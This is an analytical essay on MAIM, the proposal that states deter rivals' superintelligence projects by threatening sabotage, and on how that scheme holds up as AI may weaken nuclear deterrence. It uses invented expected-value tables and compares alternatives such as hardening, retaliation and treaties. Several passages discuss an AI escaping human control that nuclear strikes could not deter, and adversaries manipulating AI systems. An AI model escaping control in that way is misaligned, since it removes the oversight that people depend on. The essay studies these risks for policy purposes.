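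Winter-Levy gives two real examples of a large lead achieving little. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth, and the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Neither advantage has let the United States make these countries give up what they care about most.

This objection is strong because it accepts most of what MAIM's proponents say. Even if superintelligence could arrive soon, one country could get it first, and sabotage could work, a country with a secure arsenal might still do better to leave its rival alone. The objection doesn't settle whether sabotage would be worth the risk if the arsenal stopped being secure. Hendrycks and colleagues can also point to other reasons for stopping a rival's project, even when arsenals are secure.

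### Nuclear weapons do not deter an AI

The most important of these is that the rival might lose control of its AI. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities, armies and their own lives to lose. An AI that had escaped human control might have nothing comparable to lose, and a nuclear strike on the country that built it might not stop it. Fearon's argument does not cover this danger. He mentions AIs that threaten global security on their own, but writes that he has no considered views about them.

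Loss of control could be reason enough for sabotage. Suppose China counts an AI catastrophe as a loss of 2,000, the same as a nuclear war, and a maiming attack would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The attack is then worth 100, and China would accept up to a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war to carry it out. That is less than in the original example, but more than three times the risk it would accept only to prevent an American lead.

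A defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney wrote that states have an incentive to cripple a rival's AI project if they see either a large gap in capabilities or a high risk of losing control of the AI. A secure nuclear arsenal makes the gap less dangerous but does not reduce the risk of losing control.

However, fear of losing control supports mutual deterrence less well than fear of domination does. A government that takes the danger seriously should also worry about its own AI. If China sabotaged an American project because it believed superintelligence was uncontrollable, and then continued with its own, it would at most delay the danger. A government that did not take the danger seriously would not have this reason for sabotage. The five-step argument is meant to cover that government too, because it would fear domination instead, but a secure nuclear deterrent removes much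 of that fear.

### Losing everything short of survival

A trailing state also has reason to fear subnuclear dominance, a large military advantage that leaves its nuclear deterrent intact. Fearon expects AI to help countries take or defend territory that their nuclear-armed opponents do not consider vital. He cites Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. AI might also make it easier to hack an enemy's armed forces or spread distrust among its people.

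A country might keep its nuclear weapons and its government but lose its influence, its allies and much of its trade. Nuclear threats would not help much, because nobody would believe that the country was willing to risk its cities over any one of these losses.

The same reasoning limits how far the country would go to prevent subnuclear losses. If it would not risk nuclear war to keep some disputed islands, it probably would not bomb American data centres to improve its chance of keeping them. It might well try a covert cyberattack, which is much less risky. Subnuclear dominance is therefore a good reason for sabotage on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but a poor one for missile strikes. A government might go further if it expected many such losses and thought it had only one chance to prevent them all.

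The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, since attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to see. He adds that if both sides can hack each other's forces, neither will trust its own equipment enough to start a complicated operation.

### Fear of a strike that would never come

Mueller thinks that what leaders believe AI can do matters more than what it can really do, since a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could be enough to make them attack. He compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

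This point weakens Fearon's conclusion more than any particular invention does, because uncertainty affects the two sides differently. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A sensible president would doubt the claim enough not to attack. But the Chinese government could not rely on that doubt, and would be frightened by even a modest chance that the AI was right and the president believed it.

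In the invented figures, China would accept a 1.5 per cent risk of nuclear war if it were sure of keeping its deterrent. It would accept almost 3 per cent if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing the deterrent and being dominated, and slightly more than 8 per cent if it saw a 50 per cent chance. So even if Fearon is right about disarming strikes, a government that is unsure of its deterrent might still sabotage its rival's data centres.

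Mueller therefore advises the leader in the AI race not to exaggerate what the technology could do in war. He admits that the US government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies attract investment by making them. Lalwani likewise wants officials to be careful when talking about the need to race towards a wonder weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues present their own warning about a strategic monopoly as a reason for restraint, but the warning could also spread the fear that makes an attack more likely.

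Governments may also fear a rival's progress too little. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe that the United States had lost its monopoly, even though aircraft had collected radioactive samples. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, they would have little reason to attempt sabotage, even if American strategists expected it.

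A government that fears for its deterrent can respond without attacking anyone. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that gives it another way to retaliate, one that no missile shield could stop. One case cannot show what China would do about superintelligence, but it suggests that a frightened nuclear power need not turn to sabotage first.

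New weapons and decoys carry their own risks. Winter-Levy warns that launchers have more accidents when they drive faster, and that a government may let junior officers launch nuclear weapons if it fears losing contact with them. But these precautions remain useful if the original fear is mistaken, whereas a maiming attack risks war over a threat that may not exist.

The choice is harder if AI is improving quickly. Pimpale argues that sabotage can only work early, because a country with a large enough lead will already have trained the AIs it needs. A government that waits for evidence that its deterrent is failing may be too late to sabotage the project or restore the deterrent.

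## What happens to the scheme if nuclear retaliation stops being credible?

A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may act while the deterrent still works. The effect on MAIM therefore depends on when retaliation stops being credible and how early the weaker side foresees the loss.

Suppose that one nuclear power leads in AI and another trails it. The trailing state has to decide whether to sabotage the leader's project. On average it gains from doing so if

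*s* × *q* × *D* > *R*

*s* is the chance that the sabotage works, *q* is the chance that the leader would otherwise subjugate the trailing state, *D* is the harm subjugation would do to that state, and *R* is the expected harm from the leader's reply. The figures below are invented, and *D* is 100 throughout.

| Trailing state's arsenal | *s* | *q* | Value of sabotage | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
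| Sound, and expected to last | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 4 | It refrains |
| Sound now, but expected to fail | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | It attacks |
| Already useless | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 30 | Its threat is empty |

In the first two cases, the arsenal is equally effective and sabotage is equally likely to work. Only expectations about the future differ, and that difference makes sabotage eight times as valuable. *R* is small in both cases because the leader hesitates to retaliate forcefully against a state that can still destroy its cities. In the third case, the leader has superintelligence, so its defences make sabotage less likely to work and it can punish the saboteur without fearing a nuclear response.

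OpenAI staff describe a similar choice in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). In their scenario, the leading nation can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other nation can never catch up, but it can attack the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the trailing nation loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the trailing nation than attacking. They add that a nation is less likely to attack if it believes it will have time to respond to a rival's breakthrough. That belief lowers *q* in the sum above.

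### While retaliation still works

The pressure to attack is greatest while the trailing state's arsenal still works but seems likely to become ineffective soon. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, imagines a government that believes a rival is close to building an AI that could instantly neutralize the government's nuclear deterrent. He writes that the perceived "imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming even if the government has incomplete information.

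Brundage finds little comfort in the Cold War, because the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as MAD, invest in diplomacy and set up communication between their militaries. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it regularly does for AI companies.

A government that fears for its missiles and submarines could attack the sensors and forces that threaten them as well as data centres, or start a general war while it can still fight one. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might choose this kind of preventive war. Russia has fewer alternatives than China, which may expect to copy an American breakthrough. Those who proposed the scheme wrote in Time that Vladimir Putin had little chance of getting the technology first, and that he would not stand idly by if an American monopoly on power was imminent.

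The Russian example shows how MAIM could break down before any nuclear arsenal stops being an effective deterrent. Sabotage and theft are substitutes for war only while a government thinks they can work. If Russia gives up on both and still expects to lose its deterrent, it has a motive for war and no milder alternative.

The fear behind such an attack does not have to be accurate. Mueller's argument that leaders act on what they believe about AI applies to *q*, because *q* is the trailing state's own estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to strike in a crisis. They also describe the reverse mistake, in which a country enters a confrontation overconfident because it does not know that secret cyberattacks have compromised its forces.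 A government could make both mistakes at once if it feared a weapon that did not exist and did not know that its own forces no longer worked.

### While the arsenal is losing value

An arsenal could also decline over years. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster, so the decade to 2040 brings a century of progress at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one's first patrol, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retired.

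Their example is illustrative but has some basis in current research. Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, and they would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures. AI is beginning to help scientists look for such materials, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026. A breakthrough would matter to Russia and three NATO countries, which all rely heavily on missile submarines for deterrence.

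A gradual decline can be modelled in the worked example by moving every figure steadily from the second case to the third. Halfway there, *s* is 0.35 and *q* is 0.6, so sabotage is worth 21, while *R* has risen to 17. The trailing state still attacks, but its net gain has fallen from 16 to 4. The gain disappears a little over three-fifths of the way along. Waiting never makes the attack more worthwhile in this example. It can only provide better evidence that the leader really is about to escape retaliation, and that evidence arrives as the protection fades.

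Goldstein and Salib expect that a government whose deterrent is failing would try to save it before turning to sabotage, if necessary by dangerous means. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch. If the government feared that drones might assassinate the president, it could give that authority to more people. Other countries might adopt "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically, perhaps unless someone regularly sends a coded signal. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in place, causing a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not prevent this, because the weapons would not need to be launched.

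The Soviet Union built a dead hand system, and Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They doubt that an AI should make such decisions, partly because adversaries have found many ways to manipulate even the most advanced AI systems. A leading state with superintelligence would presumably be very good at such manipulation, so a weaker state that automated its launch decisions to protect its deterrent might give the leading state a new way to disable that deterrent.

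Goldstein and Salib warn that these measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. The measures would also make an exchange of sabotage more dangerous. If the leader answered a maiming attack by disrupting the saboteur's communications, it might cause a serious crisis even if the saboteur had an ordinary arsenal. With a dead hand, the disruption could block the signal that prevents a launch and start a nuclear war that neither government had ordered.

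### After the leader gets through

Once one state has superintelligence, it may be able to block any sabotage, an ability Mazarr calls a "veto power" over MAIM. He does not say that this veto would extend to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might stop every cyberattack while enemy submarines stayed hidden, in which case sabotage would fail but nuclear deterrence would survive. The third case in the table assumes that the leader can both block sabotage and ignore the trailing state's arsenal. Both assumptions matter. If sabotage kept its 0.5 chance of success, it would be worth 40 against an *R* of 30, and the trailing state would attack even with a useless arsenal.

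The calculation also assumes that the trailing state has something left to lose. With *q* at 0.8, it will probably lose everything anyway, since even an attack with a 0.2 chance of success leaves a 0.64 chance of subjugation. If a reprisal adds nothing to the loss from subjugation, it matters only in the remaining 0.36 of cases, and the expected loss from it falls from 30 to 10.8. That is less than the 16 that sabotage is worth, so a desperate government might attack after all. By then, however, its threat would have failed to deter the leader from building superintelligence.

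MAIM would also no longer be mutual. The leading state could sabotage its rivals' AI projects at little risk to itself and keep them from ever catching up.

Goldstein and Salib argue that if one country's AI disabled every other country's nuclear weapons, that country could dictate terms to the rest of the world, demanding tribute or annexing territory. They conclude that an AI able to break nuclear deterrence would be a grave threat to international security, whoever won the race to build it. But they are unsure whether any AI could do this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligent AI would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib answer that the weapons are simple, hidden and not connected to networks, though they accept that AI might be able to hack the systems that transmit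 launch orders.

Delaney considers a version of the drone attack in which small explosions temporarily block the mechanisms that launch missiles. He thinks the attack would probably miss some of these mechanisms and leave China with perhaps dozens of warheads to fire in return. In that case the arsenal would be damaged but not useless, and the trailing state would be somewhere between the second and third cases.

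Even a leading state that could subjugate its rivals might choose not to. Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to ensure victory from one large enough to win with little sacrifice. The United States might prefer trade to a confrontation with China, which might put a few American cities at risk or divert resources from an economy that was growing very fast because of AI. China would then depend on American self-restraint, which it could no longer enforce.

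China also could not stop an American project that was about to escape human control. A leading country with no serious rivals would have less reason to hurry, so it might take more care than during the race. But if it took too little care, the sabotage that MAIM's proponents expected to prevent a catastrophe would no longer be possible.

### A dilemma for MAIM

If nuclear retaliation remains credible against a state with superintelligence, other states hardly need MAIM to protect them from domination. But if it stops being credible, a weaker state loses the protection that allows it to carry out its threat to sabotage a rival's AI project.

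Fearon expects nuclear arsenals to survive, so he thinks the fear of another country reaching AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. He cites the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues only as an example of the view that AGI could matter as much as nuclear weapons did, and he does not analyse MAIM.

The second half of the dilemma does not come from a single author. Mazarr argues that a state with superintelligence could block an attack. The rest follows from the role of the saboteur's own arsenal, which discourages reprisals, limits the fighting and backs the harshest threats. Goldstein and Salib come closest to the whole dilemma, since they divide the future into the same two cases, but their question is how much it matters who wins the AGI race, and they do not discuss sabotage. The dilemma is therefore an inference from several writers' arguments, and none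 of them presents it as an objection to MAIM.

The first half of the argument depends on the word "hardly". A secure arsenal does not protect a country from another state's uncontrolled AI, and it does little to prevent subnuclear dominance, so some reasons for sabotage remain. The second half is weaker if another fear could restrain the leading state once it no longer feared nuclear retaliation. The most obvious such fear is of an AI catastrophe, which would hurt the leading state too.

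*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that this fear would be enough. In its model, two players each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to succeed takes almost everything, but a catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth nothing, and deployment by either player brings a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing each of them 500. The expected loss from catastrophe is 150 for each player, so going first is worth −50 and coming second −150. Going first is better by 100, and would still be better by 100 if the catastrophe cost each player 5,000.

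The risk is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. The risk of nuclear retaliation does not cancel out, because a country can avoid it by not attacking.

The result depends on each player expecting the other to deploy. If waiting made the rival wait too, each player would compare −50 with the value of peace, and would have more reason to wait if the catastrophe were larger. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the benefit of being first. MAIM is meant to make the second model fit better by giving each government reason to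 think its rival will be unable to deploy. Once sabotage stops working, governments lose that reason, and a shared danger may do little to slow the race.

### Today's arsenal and tomorrow's threat

The best defence of MAIM is that the two halves of the dilemma apply at different times. While its nuclear arsenal still deters retaliation, a state can sabotage AI projects that would later undermine that arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits their claim that MAIM exists alongside MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja also call MAIM the best way to maintain stability "as we develop systems that could disrupt nuclear deterrence", which implies that MAIM operates before the disruption happens.

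The defence works in the table's second case. Sabotage is worth 20 because the arsenal will probably fail, and *R* is only 4 because the arsenal has not failed yet. So the dilemma does not prove that MAIM is incoherent, but it does confine the scheme to a limited period in which the trailing state must recognize the danger, attack and survive the leader's response.

The saboteur may find retaliation harder to survive than it looks, because the leader can delay it. A government that still expects to reach superintelligence might wait to punish the saboteur until the saboteur's arsenal no longer matters. In the second case, an attack with a 0.5 chance of success leaves a 0.2 chance that the leader will later subjugate the saboteur. If the leader would treat a saboteur more harshly than it treats other states, adding a loss of 30, the expected loss from its response rises from 4 to 10, but the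 attack is still worthwhile.

Sabotage is no longer worthwhile if it usually just delays the project. If it has only a 0.2 chance of preventing subjugation for good, its value drops to 8, while the expected loss from retaliation, now and later, is 13.6. The trailing state therefore refrains even though its arsenal is sound. This is a serious difficulty, since *Against racing to AGI* rejects as implausible the idea that deterrence could permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope to hold off superintelligence only for some years.

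A delay could still be useful if the trailing state used it to deploy decoys and the other countermeasures that Fearon suggests. If these made its nuclear retaliation credible again, one successful act of sabotage might be enough, because the leader's next attempt would no longer threaten the trailing state's survival. The timing defence is therefore more convincing when the trailing state needs only enough time to restore nuclear deterrence than when it has to keep sabotaging its rival indefinitely.

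### How fast would a recursion be?

The defence also requires enough warning, which depends largely on the speed of an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time". They attribute the fear of one lasting days or weeks to Abecassis's essay for MIRI.

An attack might come too late if a recursion lasts only a few months. Suppose a government needs two months to notice a recursion, one to decide on an attack and one to carry it out. A recursion that lasts three weeks is over before the government notices it. One that lasts three months ends just as the government makes its decision. One that lasts a year leaves eight months to spare, long enough to check the evidence or try negotiating. These times are invented, and real governments could easily be slower, but a range of "months to years" includes both recursions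 that a government could stop in time and ones that it couldn't.

The companies that would run a recursion also disagree on how fast it would go. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussing a decade's worth of research "in a year, or a month". A year would probably leave time for sabotage, but a month probably would not.

Abecassis worries that a use of AI that rivals would accept, such as writing software autonomously, is too close to one that gives its owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training by training it further or giving it better tools. Rivals who correctly judged a model harmless in January might therefore be wrong about it by March, even if nobody had started an obvious new project.

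How soon AI could undermine nuclear retaliation depends as much on the kind of weapon as on the speed of the research. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so it could be ready almost as soon as an AI designed it. Satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors take much longer to build. Mazarr expects many of the benefits of advanced AI to take years to arrive, because scientists have to validate discoveries and manufacturers have to make the products. He also expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

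The timing defence looks strong if the main threat to an arsenal is hardware. The trailing state's nuclear weapons would then keep working throughout the recursion and for some time afterwards, so they would protect a saboteur for as long as sabotage could stop the AI. But if the main threat is a cyberweapon, the arsenal could fail within days of sabotage becoming impossible.

But slow threats also weaken the case for sabotage, because they give a government time to make its forces harder to find. This narrows the middle range of speeds in which Delaney thinks MAIM works best, since the danger has to grow too fast for a country to adapt its arsenal but slowly enough for that country to sabotage the AI.

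### What the evidence from 2026 adds

By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of an intelligence explosion were arguably visible, because AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. They cited PostTrainBench, a 2026 test of whether AI agents can handle post-training, the training that developers give a model after its initial training. They also cited sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

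This evidence makes a recursion look nearer than it did when Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal. We can infer less from it about how long a recursion would take, because an AI that speeds up human researchers is not yet designing its successors alone. The evidence also supports Delaney's view that the red line is fuzzy. Rivals could argue for months about whether a country had crossed it, using up the warning time that a slow recursion was supposed to provide.

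Surveys offer only indirect evidence about how long a recursion would take. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The question was about technology in general, and the result is compatible with a recursion that takes months or years.

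More time can also increase the risk. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, whereas Brundage regards speed as the danger. Both can be true for MAIM, because a slow recursion gives a government time to carry out justified sabotage but also gives every government more time to make a mistake. If false alarms bring a 3 per cent chance of an attack each month, the chance of at least one attack during a two-year recursion is about 52 per cent.

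Transparency would help with both problems, but AI research may become easier to hide. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary might find it essentially impossible to detect discoveries made inside a small data centre. They recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in published research.

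A reader commenting on Delaney's article argues that AI training could become cheap enough to conceal. If the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion now will cost about $4 million in five years. The reader expects the great powers to sabotage each other at a low level for a few years, until one of them can train an AI capable of an intelligence recursion at a secret site. A rival's nuclear arsenal might still deter retaliation for sabotage, but the rival would not know where to attack.

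## Can stability be had without threatening sabotage?

Saboteurs must be able to find their target, so secret training sites would prevent sabotage. Some strategists want governments to stop relying on sabotage even while it is still possible. They would instead protect AI projects, promise restraint, threaten retaliation or limit AI by treaty. All these alternatives leave nuclear weapons in place, so it matters what each one relies on them to do and how much of it would still work if nuclear retaliation stopped being credible.

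### Protect, threaten or reassure

In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways a country can avert attacks on its own AI projects. They correspond roughly to deterrence by denial, deterrence by punishment and the offer of rewards. He does not compare how much they rely on nuclear weapons, but that follows from how each one works.

| Approach | Main measures | What it needs from nuclear deterrence | If nuclear retaliation stops being credible |
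|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Hardening, concealment, active defences, spare capacity | A deterrent to attacks too large to absorb | It still stops many small attacks |
| Threaten | Retaliation against the attacking country | The heaviest penalty | Only lighter penalties remain |
| Reassure | Transparency, shared technology, restraint | A guarantee that the leader cannot conquer its rivals | Rivals have to trust the leader's promises |

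Protection works even if nobody believes the owner's threats. But the owner has to accept its burdens in advance, including slower research, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Mueller adds that denial works poorly against attacks that cost almost nothing. If a hacking attempt costs 1 and success is worth 100, even a 2 per cent chance of success makes it worth trying. A well-protected country therefore still needs some way to punish cheap attacks.

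Threats can rely on forces that a country already has. Mueller thinks that American nuclear weapons may do much to deter an attack large enough to cripple the country's AI industry, and that much the same is true of China's. Neither arsenal is likely to deter small or ambiguous attacks. A government could make its lesser threats more believable by putting AI facilities near civilians, since an attack there would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites because they want sabotage to remain a usable option, whereas a government that relies on threats wants to deter it.

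Reassurance makes peace more attractive. The United States might exchange technology with Chinese companies, or develop AI with allies that Beijing expected to moderate American behaviour. Mueller thinks such offers work best when the benefits are continuous and stop if either side misbehaves. He is less hopeful about reassuring China than about reassuring other countries, because reputations change slowly and a country racing hard for AGI has trouble looking harmless.

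A government cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them exposed to reassure rivals. But Mueller notes that most protective measures add little offensive power, so they need not alarm rivals as much as new missiles would. He also favours better tracing of secret attacks, which makes punishment more credible and seems to have no comparable drawback.

### Riding out an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies mainly on protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy is meant to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Its name recalls nuclear forces that can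 ride out a first strike and still retaliate.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review, says the strategy would create one American agency to monitor foreign AI and another to organize rapid countermeasures. The review argues that new bureaucracies would probably not speed anything up, and that Beijing might mistake hardening for preparation to seize a technological monopoly. Its most serious objection is that if AI improves itself fast enough, a country that survives the transition may only delay becoming irrelevant.

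Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- **Restraint.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- **Intelligence.** Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress and about dangerous uses of AI.
- **Investment.** The United States would keep up in AI so that it never felt desperate enough to attack.
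- **Resilience.** It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruptions.

The last element matters most to Mazarr because he expects a series of separate dangers instead of one sudden leap to dominance. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, or a model might cause serious harm that nobody intended. Nuclear weapons would not deter either danger, so preparing for such dangers would remain useful even if nuclear deterrence failed.

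Resilience lowers the chance that sabotage works, and restraint lowers the chance of subjugation that the trailing country fears, so combining them can deter sabotage with less of each than either would require alone. In the earlier example of a country whose arsenal is sound but expected to fail, sabotage had a 0.5 chance of working, the chance of subjugation was 0.4 and subjugation meant a loss of 100. Sabotage was therefore worth 20, against an expected loss of 4 from the leader's reply. To deter it through resilience alone, the leader would have to cut the chance of success below 0.1. But if resilience cuts that chance to 0.2 and restraint cuts the feared chance of subjugation to 0.15, sabotage is worth only 3, less than the expected loss, and the trailing country refrains.

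Reassurance on this scale probably requires secure nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that can still retaliate doesn't need to trust an American promise very much, but it would have to rely on that promise for its survival if it lost that ability. Mazarr concedes that governments might think differently if a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence made one side fear strategic defeat. He thinks this unlikely, and says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing the competition as gradual for now.

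If nuclear deterrence did fail, resilience would protect the leader much better than its rivals. An American data centre that survived Chinese sabotage would still be useful to Washington, but a surviving Chinese data centre would not stop the United States from using a better AI to dominate China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons probably only buy time to build a more resilient deterrent, and that a country without a comparable AI base could not build one fast enough. Frelinger and Mueller's second task, developing countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons, is therefore the more important one for a country that has fallen behind, but also the one it is least able to carry out.

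### Should data centres be hardened?

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave data centres used to pursue superintelligence exposed to attack, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left cities exposed. Mazarr replies that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides had forces that could survive a first strike, and neither depended on constantly threatening to launch one.

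Both sides can find some support in the treaty, since it also let each country defend some of its missiles. They disagree about whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that protecting something can make deterrence less stable. Hiding a missile submarine at sea doesn't expose the enemy's submarines, but an AI project protected in a bunker might eventually find a way to locate them. Hardening that project could therefore make deterrence less stable, as a missile shield can.

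Mazarr is right that the safety of exposed cities depended on missiles that could survive a first strike. An exposed data centre has no such protection if the saboteur expects little retaliation. Friedman makes the same point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* about a plan that would deliberately keep data centres vulnerable. He calls them economic hostages that a government might destroy or seize during a false alarm.

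A hardened data centre that keeps computing after an attack can make sabotage pointless, but unlike a second-strike missile force, it cannot be used to punish the attacker. Mazarr also wants states to keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", and against a nuclear power these would presumably have to include nuclear weapons.

Data centres also differ from Cold War cities in why they would be vulnerable. Mueller observes that cities were vulnerable mainly because physics made missile defence difficult, not because the United States wanted them to be. MAIM asks governments to choose vulnerability. Even if the United States agreed, it would find it hard to make its AI industry vulnerable, because the industry is large, has spare capacity and is mostly privately owned. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states could agree to concentrate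 their computing power and disclose how much they had. They would then have to stay vulnerable as the technology changed.

Which policy is better depends largely on the nuclear balance. If arsenals are secure, hardening data centres does little harm, because no country's survival depends on being able to destroy a rival's. Leaving them exposed would only encourage needless attacks. If AI is about to make arsenals useless, hardening could remove the last way to prevent that. The RAND authors' advice therefore suits a world where nuclear deterrence lasts, while Hendrycks and colleagues' advice suits one where it may not.

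Governments might avoid the choice by hardening ordinary data centres and leaving exposed only those capable of an intelligence recursion, but they would need a reliable way to tell the two apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a similar way to separate military from civilian AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to use distinctive hardware or other markers that outsiders could check. An intelligence recursion would be harder to mark this way, because a company could run one on the same chips it used the day before to answer customers' questions.

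### A promise of massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney raise the option of combining hardening, secrecy and a promise of massive retaliation. Unlike MAIM or a negotiated slowdown, this would keep open the chance of a decisive American victory. It might also be easier to defend in domestic politics, since opponents could portray talks held under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail.

Hiding a project can make rivals more afraid of it. In the earlier example, a country with a lasting arsenal saw a 0.05 chance of subjugation. Sabotage with a 0.5 chance of success was therefore worth 2.5, less than the expected loss of 4 from retaliation, so the country refrained. Suppose it can no longer see what the leader is doing and thinks the chance of subjugation is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. Its average estimate rises to 0.225, and sabotage is now worth 11.25. Secrecy can therefore provoke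 an attack on a project that may be harmless, unless hardening or the promise of retaliation outweighs the added fear.

Governments also dislike binding themselves so firmly. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out specific threats over the past decade. He mentions the extreme solution of automating retaliation, as in the "doomsday machine" imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. This would make the promise more believable, but one false alarm or misidentified hacker could start a war.

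No other alternative depends as much on nuclear weapons. If the threatening country's arsenal stopped working, only the hardening and concealment would remain. If its rival's arsenal failed instead, the threat would become more credible, because the threatening country could retaliate without risking its own cities. But a rival that expected this would have good reason to attack while its arsenal still worked.

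### Limits that both sides could accept

Under both MAIM and the promise of retaliation, each government decides for itself what the other may build. A treaty could settle this in advance. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. All four lead researchers work at MIRI, including David Abecassis, who also criticized MAIM. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could make it safe, which they think might take decades.

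The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The higher limit is low by today's standards, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which are advanced AI chips, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies would search for hidden ones.

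The two limits work together. If each of 16 chips did 500 trillion useful calculations a second, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, after five years the same chips could match that result in about six days. The agreement therefore restricts research on AI algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

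Verification would be intrusive. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and an inspector looking for violations could also learn military or commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues accept this risk and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy called "Freedom of Action", under which the United States would invest in ways to verify agreements so that it could decide later whether to make one.

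Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join willingly and suggest economic sanctions to persuade the rest. Sanctions might work on a country that imports its chips and has no nuclear weapons. They have worked poorly on North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and the United States and China would be harder still to coerce.

If one superpower caught the other cheating, its mildest response would be to resume its own AI development. When the United States abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia could respond gradually because its missiles could still get through. A secure arsenal would similarly give the victim of cheating time to catch up. Without a secure arsenal, the victim might have to attack at once or risk domination.

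### Is restraint in each country's interest?

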